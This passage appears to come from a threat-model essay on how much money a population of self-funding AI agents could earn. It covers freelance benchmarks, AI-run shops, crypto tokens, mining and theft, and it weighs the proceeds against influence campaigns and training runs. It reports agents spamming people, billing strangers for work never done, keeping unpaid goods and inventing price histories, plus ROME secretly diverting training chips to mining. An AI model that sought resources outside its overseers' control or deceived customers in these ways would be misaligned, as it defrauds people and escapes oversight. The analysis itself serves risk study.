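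Counting chips is safer. At 20 copies per chip, the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra could run 2 million copies of K3.1 Pro. Running them for the 90 to 120 days that the training took is equivalent to running 490,000 to 660,000 copies for a year.

An estimate based on prices is lower. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of using the model at just under $6 an hour, or about $53,000 a year around the clock. At that retail price, the $500 million to $1 billion spent on training it would pay for only 9,500 to 19,000 copies for a year. If OpenAI's serving costs were 15% of its revenue, as Anthropic's are, the same money would run about 63,000 to 127,000 copies at cost.

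So the 2026 ratio is between about ten thousand and several hundred thousand copies, compared with Karnofsky's several hundred million. This doesn't refute his figure, because he was describing a later and much larger training run. If training runs keep growing and the cost of running a copy doesn't, the ratio will grow.

Half a million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about 2 million full-time employees. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Copies may also think much faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

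Running enough AI agents to match hundreds of millions of workers would take most of the industry's new chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027, running today's best models, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

After the training run, someone also has to pay to run copies of the model. A reader asked Karnofsky what happens if a developer has spent 99% of its budget on training. He answered that investors would probably provide as much money again once the model had proved so valuable, and that computing would soon get cheaper anyway. That is plausible for a company, but a self-funding population of AI agents that had spent all its money renting a cluster would lose the chips when the lease ended and have to earn more money to run copies.

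### Copies or training?

With $1 billion, a population of AI agents could rent enough chips to run about 457,000 copies of K3.1 Pro for a year. It could instead pay for 70% to 93% of one final training run like GPT-6 Astra's, with nothing left for experiments.

The copies look like the better purchase. They can earn money from the first day, and the population can add or drop them as prices change. A training run earns nothing for three or four months and may fail. If it succeeds, the lead won't last long, because open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and the population could soon download a similarly good one for free.

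Suppose a better model raised each copy's income by 10%, or $250 a month in the earlier example. Over four months, each copy would earn an extra $1,000. The population would need at least 1.1 million copies to recover the cost of the final run alone, and more than 2 million if it also had to pay for experiments. A smaller population would do better to spend $42,000 on reinforcement learning for its most profitable line of work.

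Extra copies eventually become less valuable. If new copies only took customers from the old ones, spending another $1 billion on them would be a waste, and training a better model might be the only way to increase income. Training also makes more sense if companies stop publishing weights, because the population would then keep its lead for longer.

A population of K3.1 Pro copies trying to overtake the leading AI companies would need a better model than theirs, and adding more copies would not by itself produce one. Half a million copies could do a great deal of research, but they would also need chips to run experiments. Most of the R&D computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The population would be competing with companies like Anthropic, whose computing bill is now running at about $40 billion a year.

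## Freelance work: the Remote Labor Index and agents looking for jobs

An agent that had to pay these bills itself would probably look for freelance work first. Sites such as Upwork let clients hire people they never meet, and the whole job can take place on a computer. Researchers have measured how much of this work AI can do, and a few people have let agents try to earn money from similar work. The measurements are much more encouraging than the results of those attempts.

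### How the index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects that freelance professionals had already completed. Each project consists of a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

The projects represent over 6,000 hours of human work worth $143,991. The average project was worth about $600 and took 29 hours, so freelancers earned roughly $21 an hour. The median value was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, so a minority of large projects account for much of the money.

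An agent receives the brief and the files and submits its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which its work is accepted. The judges agreed about 94% of the time, although Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. Judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each decision, and a client who had to use the work might find more faults.

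### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude. Agents handed in corrupt files, drew pictures out of basic shapes, and in one case made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By February 2026 the top score had risen only to about 4%.

Then it rose much faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in the summer on 218 of the 240 projects. The US government restricted access to the model before the judges could assess the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score on all 240 was 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that created the index with Scale AI. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2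 scored 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

More time and better tools explain some of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), points out that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a data-centre chip where a project needed one, and a second agent to criticise their work. The rise in scores therefore overstates how much the models have improved. This matters little here, because a self-funding agent could use the same software and the same kind of critic.

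### What a score is worth

If successes were spread evenly by value, a score of 41.3% would be worth about $59,000 at human prices. The first round of results suggests that they may not be, because the six leading agents mostly passed the cheaper projects. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720, an average of $287 each, compared with about $3,600 in total if the spread had been even. The six leading agents had 25 successes between them, worth an average of about $230 each.

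If Fable 5.2's 99 successes were worth as much on average as Manus's, they would total about $28,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the Center for AI Safety found that newer models do at least as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, and Brand and Burnham note that longer projects generally paid more.

The agent also has to pay for every attempt, including failed ones. Nobody seems to have published the average cost of an attempt, but the testers set spending limits. The limit was $30 per project in the first round, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard. In July it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The table shows what 240 attempts would cost if every one reached the limit, assuming Fable 5.2 had the same limit as Fable 5.

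| Agent | Projects passed | Value if spread evenly | Cost of 240 attempts at the limit | Cost per project passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $3,600 | $7,200 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $9,000 | $12,000 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | $22,800 | $36,000 | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | $59,000 | $36,000 | $360 |

Only Fable 5.2 would make money at the limit, and it would still lose money on a typical $200 project. These costs are upper bounds, though, because the testers chose limits that most attempts would not reach. On a different set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At that price, 240 attempts would cost about $6,400, or $64 per project passed. Freelance projects are probably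 longer than those tasks, so the real cost per project passed is likely between $64 and $360.

An open-weight model could be cheaper still. Under the earlier assumptions, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about 70 cents an hour from Moonshot, so a 24-hour attempt would cost about $17. If it matched Fable 5's 15.8% pass rate, each project passed would cost about $106, against an average value of $600. The cost of inference no longer looks like the main obstacle to earning a living this way.

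### The cost of failure and checking

Dividing the total bill by the number of successes is simple, but it hides how much the failures cost. With separate prices for the two outcomes, the formula is:

cost per success = c_s + c_f × (1 − p)/p

Here c_s is the cost of a successful attempt, c_f is the cost of a failed one, and p is the chance of success. At a 41.3% success rate, an agent fails about 1.4 times for every success. If failed and successful attempts cost the same, each success costs 2.4 times as much as a single attempt.

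Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared different ways of connecting models to tools on one software task, and found that the median failed run used 2.2 times as many input tokens as the median completed one. Failing agents kept working instead of giving up early. If the same ratio applied to the cost of freelance projects, the total cost per success, including failed attempts, would be about 4.2 times the cost of one successful attempt at a 41.3% score, and about 13 times at 15.8%.

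Long jobs could be much worse. A common way to model them assumes that the agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. Suppose that its chance of success halves with every eight hours a person would need, and that inference costs $5 for each of those hours. At $21 an hour for a person:

| Length of job for a person | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
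|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | $80 | $168 |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | $960 | $504 |
| 40 hours | 3.1% | $6,400 | $840 |

The agent costs half as much as a person for a day's work but nearly eight times as much for a week's. Cheaper inference helps only a little, because adding eight hours of work cancels out a halving of its price.

But this model doesn't fit the Remote Labor Index, because success rates there don't fall as projects get longer. An agent can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The model fits coding better, so it would matter more for an agent selling long programming jobs.

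Checking work before delivery should reduce the number of failures that reach a client, but it also costs money. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents on a test of computer work scored 62.7% with one round of review, at $0.47 per attempt. A second round raised the score to 65.6% and the cost to $0.61. Each additional success cost about $4.80, which is a small expense on a $200 project but nearly five times the price of a $1 task. The effect of the second round also varied by model. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by almost 11 points but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by more than two.

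The larger problem is that AI reviewers approve too much bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human reviewers. It then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%. Even if the judge passed every project that people did, more than half of the work it approved would have been unacceptable to a client. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer would have had to open the 3D model to see that the model was malformed.

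*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar weakness in current models, which preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

A program can often check the results of technical work, but the check has to be a good one. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one measure of the distortion in a simulated circuit gave a few percent, while the full recording showed about 41%. An agent that relied on the first number would have submitted a bad design for payment.

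### What the index leaves out

An agent in the test starts with a client, a complete brief and all the necessary files, whereas a real freelancer has to find the client first. This is hard for newcomers, which *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives as a reason for recruiting only experienced Upwork workers for an experiment. The freelancers who supplied projects for the index had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. Their prices reflect that record, and an agent with a new account would probably have to charge much less.

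The agent would also have to prove its identity. Freelance sites generally require a real person or company behind each account, and a population of agents would need many accounts, since one freelancer could not plausibly finish thousands of projects in a month. People have got around such checks with false or borrowed identities, but an agent that did the same would again depend on human helpers or crime.

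Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the test work from one fixed set of instructions, whereas real clients often explain what they want over several rounds. A client's comments after delivery might help an agent fix work that the judges would have failed, but each revision would add inference costs, and an unhappy client could demand a refund or leave a bad review. Assuming the site charges a 10% fee, Fable 5.2's $59,000 would also fall to about $53,000.

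Mazeika and colleagues also left out tutoring, project management, search engine optimisation and back-end programming, because the judges couldn't easily assess them from a finished file. The remaining projects lean heavily towards images, video and 3D design, where current models are weak. An agent free to choose its own jobs could concentrate on code and text and might do better than its score. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people delegating more tasks to AI while still planning and checking the work. That would be profitable for the companies that sell AI, but the agents would still have a sponsor.

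### Agents that looked for work

The clearest account of an agent looking for freelance jobs is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, from samiopenlife's blog, which is written in the agent's own voice. According to the post, the agent had $30 a day to spend on inference. It earned $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client, and nothing after that. Clients on a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another site listed it but brought in no work. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts without giving a reason.

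The agent's income covered about 2% of its spending. To break even, it would have needed 47 contracts like the first one, or about four a week. It completed the one job it got, so finding customers and keeping accounts, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure, seem to have been harder for it than the work itself.

In *I gave my AI agent $50*, published on the website Indie Hackers in March 2026, a developer described a more successful agent called Earendel. It earned $880 in a week by selling collections of AI prompts, enough to buy itself a computer. The developer approved its tweets, solved CAPTCHAs for it, and wrote a Reddit post that drew more than 200,000 views. Buyers could choose their price, and one paid $185 for a product listed at $12. Many of them were presumably paying to support an amusing experiment, so a thousand more agents with the same story would not each earn $880.

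Both accounts are self-reported, and each concerns a single agent. People are also more likely to publish an account that makes a good story, whether of success or failure. Two field tests provide better evidence, although neither focused on freelance sites.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had spent about $2,800 on inference and $360 on other purchases, and earned nothing. Inference averaged about $5.50 an hour per agent, nearly eight times the price assumed here for K3.1 Pro.

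Some agents behaved badly. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and spammed them so heavily that one recipient complained publicly. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the testers immediately cancelled the invoices. Nearly every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

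The second test used the best models available and stricter rules. Andon Labs, a research group that studies AI-run businesses, had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email, so they didn't face the identity problem. They were not allowed to send unsolicited offers, and they had to sell something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot.

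*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89, mainly because it spent so little.

These tests lasted only three days, and many human freelancers would also earn nothing in their first three days, so the results don't show that agents can't support themselves. But ability to do the work is a poor guide to income. Fable 5.2 can pass about two in five freelance projects when someone hands it the brief, yet it failed to make a profit in any of five businesses on its own.

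### How much money is there?

However good agents were at finding clients, they could not earn more than those clients spend. Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026) cites a count by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025. At $600 each, the average in the Remote Labor Index, those projects would be worth about $1.3 billion, which is a rough estimate of the limit.

That is probably too low, because many Upwork contracts pay by the hour and last for months. Upwork reported that clients spent about $4 billion through the site in 2024. With Fiverr and smaller competitors included, $5 billion a year is a reasonable round number for the large platforms together. The earlier population of 167,000 copies would have to take in all of that money to have $1 billion left over.

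The part of the market best suited to agents is shrinking. Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, and the median project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $200. Huxiu reports that the number of writing projects fell by 32% and of translation projects by 20%. Entry-level projects, where a new account would have its best chance, fell by 29% in the first half of 2026. A client who is happy with AI's work can ask a chatbot for it instead of hiring an unknown agent.

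Demand for AI-related work is growing, but so is the number of people offering it. Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative work in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Newcomers may not qualify for the better-paid projects, though, since nearly half of the AI-related IT projects in Huxiu's figures called for expert-level experience.

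Suppose agents nevertheless won 1% or 10% of the $5 billion. The table shows what that income would buy if it were all spent on one thing, without subtracting the costs of earning it.

| What the income buys | 1% share: $50 million a year | 10% share: $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies of K3.1 Pro on rented chips for a year | 23,000 copies | 228,000 copies |
| Adding copies at $2,000 each | 25,000 copies | 250,000 copies |
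| Influence campaigns the size of Project Lakhta | 4 | 41 |
| A final training run like GPT-6 Astra's | About 4% of the cost | 36% to 45% of the cost |

A 1% share would therefore pay for a sizeable population or several large influence campaigns, but even a 10% share would fall well short of the cost of a frontier training run. If the lower estimate of $1.3 billion is right, these amounts are about a quarter as large, and a 1% share would pay for roughly one Project Lakhta.

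If copies kept a fifth of what they earned, as in the earlier example, a 10% share would leave a surplus of $100 million a year. That would fund Project Lakhta eight times over but cover less than a tenth of the cost of the final training run. A 1% share would leave $10 million a year, about 15 times the $648,000 cost of the AI version of the Internet Research Agency's American campaign.

Earning $500 million at $600 a project would take about 830,000 accepted projects a year. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the agents would need to attempt about 2 million, nearly as many as Vollna counted on Upwork in all of 2025. Unless the agents could recognise their own failures before delivery, about 1.2 million clients would receive work they couldn't use. Refunds and bad reviews would probably get most of the accounts closed long before the agents reached a 10% share.

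## AI-run shops and crypto wallets: Project Vend and Truth Terminal

A shopkeeper needs only goods that people will buy for more than they cost, not a freelance account or a client with a brief. Agents have run several real shops, some for months. Other AI systems have gained money much faster through cryptocurrency. A windfall can bring in more than years of shopkeeping, but to grow, a population of agents would need an income that many copies could earn at once.

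### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

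Claudius lost money, largely by charging too little. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius took its steepest loss by selling them for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them and offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. It also passed up a profitable sale. When someone offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

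In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had better tools that let it see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was making it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but it largely stopped having weeks with a loss. By December 2025 the business had four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, though it still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

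A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The two agents sometimes spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence".

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the Anthropic machine is still running and that there are others at OpenAI and xAI. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, who doubted in June that humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and Andon Labs doesn't seem to have published accounts that would show whether he is right.

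Anthropic's staff may also be unusually easy customers by now, because they got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, persuaded their own AI-run machine to give away its entire stock. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists placed orders with another Andon agent, it lost track of several orders and then rushed to buy everything the night before the deadline.

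### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, that makes models easier to compare. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

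Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* includes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The table compares this estimate with the models' average scores from September 2026, some of which come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
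| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $8,314 | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, although it leads many other tests. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also recalled the paper about the benchmark and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as part of a test, so its score may understate what it could do in a real shop.

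Other scores may be too high. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations. Real suppliers would eventually stop delivering to a customer like that.

The simulation also makes restocking free. The model moves goods into the machine with a software tool, but a real shop would have to pay someone to drive there. Two two-hour visits a week at $25 an hour would cost $5,200 a year.

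Inference is a smaller expense. A run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The instructions give models a price of $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, but Andon Labs reports each run's real cost separately from the score.

GLM-5.2's profit of about $7,800 a year would fall to roughly $1,600 after subtracting $5,200 for restocking and $1,000 for inference. At that rate, a copy would need about 15 months to save the $2,000 used earlier as the price of adding another copy, not counting the cost of a second vending machine.

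### A store with rent to pay

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, has much higher costs. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna stocks the store with books, candles, games and snacks, and manages the human employees.

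After about five months, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate, who found that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens alone. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. One of these figures may come from confusing the money lost with the money left. Either way, the store lost at least $8,000 a month.

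Luna calculated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg report. That looks too low if it means sales, because rent of about $250 a day and $230 for two full-time clerks, at an assumed $20 an hour, would use up nearly all of it. If the goods cost half their selling price, the store would have to sell about $960 worth a day to break even, before paying for any inference. About an hour into a shift, one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

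The clerks do much of the managing too. One described the job as almost running the store while an AI held a checklist, and another said she had to manage her boss, Luna, because it forgot things. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the store without staff and forced it to close.

### Fifteen shops without staff

An online business avoids the rent and clerks of a physical shop. The 15 loss-making businesses in Andon Labs' field test were all online, and together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, according to the figures in the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

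Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, worth about $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. All the buyers came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

That is more encouraging than the overall result. If Fable 5.2 had matched the 4% rate with the same advertising, its sales would have been about $1,640. The extra $940, before the cost of producing the additional orders, would have covered nearly all of the $1,013 that its five businesses lost. The products were also useful and the buyers were strangers, so the sales didn't depend on the novelty of an AI shopkeeper. But 11 sales in just over three days before Christmas is a very small sample.

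### Who pays for inference and human help?

The $2,742 loss excludes the cost of inference. Bottleneck Labs paid an average of $5.50 an hour for its agents. At that rate, 77 hours would cost about $420 per business, or $6,350 for all 15, more than twice the published loss. With K3.1 Pro at 70 cents an hour, inference for all 15 would cost about $810.

Neither of Anthropic's reports on the office shop gives the cost of inference. In the first phase, Claudius had to pay for physical labour. But by the second, people were stocking shelves, checking purchases and rescuing the agents from bad deals, and Anthropic does not indicate that the shop paid for all of that time. For example, Claudius and its chief executive were about to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price when a staff member told them that US law bans trading in onion futures.

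The chief executive set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter and a minimum margin of 50%. If the shop had met both, it would have had about $2,500 a month left after paying for its goods. Running three agents around the clock on K3.1 Pro would cost about $1,530 a month, and paying someone $25 an hour to restock for ten hours a week would cost another $1,080, so the shop would lose about $110 a month. With one agent instead of three, it would make about $900 a month.

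So an office shop might cover its full costs if it was busy and cheap to run, but the published results don't show that any has. Andon Market's real losses may also be larger than its balance shows, because Andon Labs formally employs the clerks and guarantees their pay, and it's unclear how much of their wages comes out of Luna's $100,000.

### Truth Terminal's windfall

The chatbot Truth Terminal received far more money than any of these shops without selling anything. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, built it by fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model and let it post on X in mid-2024. Its posts mixed crude jokes with an invented religion based on an obscene internet meme. In July 2024, after a public exchange with the chatbot, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant. That would pay for inference for one copy of K3.1 Pro running around the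 clock for about eight years.

In October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token in minutes. Truth Terminal promoted it. GOAT's market value passed $300 million within days and peaked at about $1.3 billion in mid-November.

The chatbot hadn't created the GOAT token, and its wallet held only about 2 million GOAT, or 0.2% of the supply, worth about $2.5 million at the peak price. People who had launched other tokens also sent it some of theirs, presumably hoping for a mention. At its peak, the whole wallet was reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. By late 2025, GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak value.

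Ayrey held the keys to the wallet and reviewed the chatbot's posts before they went out. Truth Terminal could generate requests for money but couldn't spend any without his agreement. It had a very rich sponsor, but in the four-level scheme of Qu and colleagues it was a tool-assisted agent, far from self-funding. Ayrey has since set up a foundation to look after Truth Terminal's assets.

### Why a token's market value can't be spent

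A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The latest price may come from a trade worth a few dollars, and nobody has promised to buy the rest at that price.

Many new tokens trade against a pool, which holds some of the tokens and some other currency. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds T tokens and R dollars, someone who sells n tokens to it receives:

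dollars received = R × n / (T + n)

Suppose there are 1 billion tokens, and the pool holds $1 million and 10 million of the tokens. The price is 10 cents per token, so the market value is $100 million. The table excludes fees and trades by anyone else.

| Tokens sold | Value at the starting price | Dollars received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,900 | 9.8 cents |
| 10 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 2.5 cents |
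| 90 million | $9 million | $900,000 | 0.1 cents |

No sale could take more than $1 million out of the pool, although the token's market value is $100 million. A holder who sold 9% of the supply would get about a tenth of its apparent value and leave everyone else's tokens nearly worthless.

GOAT was easier to sell than this because it also traded on large exchanges. Truth Terminal could probably have sold 2 million tokens gradually without losing much to the price rule. The greater danger was that other holders, who had bought GOAT because of the chatbot, might have rushed to sell if they learned that its wallet was selling. The less popular tokens in the wallet would have been harder to sell near their quoted prices.

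Truth Terminal's income also depended on attention that was hard to repeat. It was widely described as the first AI millionaire, which gave people a reason to buy the token. Other developers soon launched many tokens tied to AI agents, and most lost the bulk of their value in early 2025.

### Models as traders

Trading could be a steadier way to make money from cryptocurrency, and an agent can do it all day without a shop or customers. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with real money, in a contest called Alpha Arena. It lasted a little over two weeks. These are the changes in account value after trading fees:

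| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $43,000. Fees made up a large part of the losses for the models that traded most. Gemini 2.5 Pro made more than 200 trades and paid about $1,300 in fees, or 13% of its starting money.

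The results don't include inference costs. Running K3.1 Pro around the clock for the whole contest would cost about $290, compared with Qwen's profit of roughly $2,200. But Qwen traded with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses, and one of six entrants could do this well by luck. In a later Nof1 contest with US shares, an experimental version of Grok made money while most of the other models lost it. The models in the first contest are now more than a year old, and current ones may trade better.

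Better models might not help a population of agents much, because in futures trading one trader's gain is another's loss and the exchange charges both a fee, so copies can't all profit by trading with one another. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same trades, so they would mostly win or lose together.

### ROME and the income from mining

Cryptocurrency mining needs no customers. A miner's computer performs calculations for a network, which pays the miner in new coins. ROME, the experimental agent built by scientists linked to Alibaba, started mining while still in training.

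While being trained on Alibaba's cloud, the AI agent ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the chips meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to, and its developers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning. They found out when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They suspected an outside hacker or a configuration error until they compared the times of the alerts with the agent's activity. They did not report how much ROME earned, so the case is evidence that an agent may look for resources without being told to, but not that it can support itself by mining.

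Mining is also a poor use of such chips. Ethereum, which used to be by far the most profitable coin to mine on graphics chips, abandoned mining in September 2022. Mining other coins typically earns a high-end chip between a few dozen cents and a few dollars a day. If a data-centre chip earned $3 a day, renting it at the rate assumed earlier would cost 40 times as much, or $120 a day. The $3 wouldn't cover the electricity either, which would cost about $4.70 a day for one of the newest chips at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

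Mining therefore pays only if someone else pays the bills, as Alibaba did for ROME. Even then, an agent with a stolen chip would usually gain more by running more copies on it. The chip could run about 20 copies of K3.1 Pro as part of a full deployment, which would save them $120 a day in rent.

The total payout for most coins also doesn't grow when more miners join. Monero, a favourite of criminals who mine on hacked computers, releases about 432 new coins a day. At an assumed price of $300 per coin, all its miners would receive about $47 million a year. A population of agents could take a larger share only by displacing other miners.

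### What a thousand copies could repeat

Steady trade is the easiest of these incomes to copy. A thousand vending machines, each making GLM-5.2's adjusted profit of $1,600 a year, would bring in $1.6 million a year, enough to fund two influence campaigns like the AI version of the Internet Research Agency's. But restocking them would take about 4,000 hours a week, the work of 100 full-time employees. The operator would also need permission to place the machines in a thousand buildings, and any landlord could stop one by unplugging it.

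Online shops like Fable 5.2's would be much easier to multiply if they became profitable. They could sell many different things, though copies that sold the same product would compete for advertising space and customers. A thousand copies could mine cryptocurrency on a thousand stolen chips, but at $3 a day each they would earn only about $1.1 million a year. They would also have to keep the chips' owners from noticing.

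Only one of a thousand copies of Truth Terminal could have become the first AI millionaire. The copies might still launch many tokens in the hope that one succeeds, since a launch costs very little and a single success could pay for hundreds of failures. Only around 1% of tokens on Pump.fun attract enough buyers to move to an ordinary trading pool, and few of those ever come close to GOAT's value.

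One windfall could still matter a great deal to a small population that could already make a profit. At $2,000 per copy, Andreessen's $50,000 would have paid for 25 copies. A population growing by 25% a month from a single copy would need more than 14 months to reach that number. With $2.5 million, it could start with 1,250 copies, which it would otherwise need about 32 months to reach. If its copies couldn't cover their costs, the money would only delay the population's end, as it did for the seedbox fleet that started with €10,000 and no income.

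## Theft on a national scale: North Korea's hackers and a simulated AI test

People chose to give Truth Terminal its money, whereas North Korea's hackers have been stealing theirs for about a decade. They are the best-documented group that uses online crime to help fund a strategic programme, in this case nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The amounts they have stolen give a rough idea of how much a large, skilled and well-protected organisation could make from theft.

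### Yearly thefts

North Korea has stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 100 thefts since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on October 30, 2026, by TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments. The country stole $7.4 billion of that in 2026 alone. TRM Labs' competitor Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole $1.7 billion in 2022, according to OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea*.

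| Period | Total stolen | Largest theft | Largest theft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | 23% |
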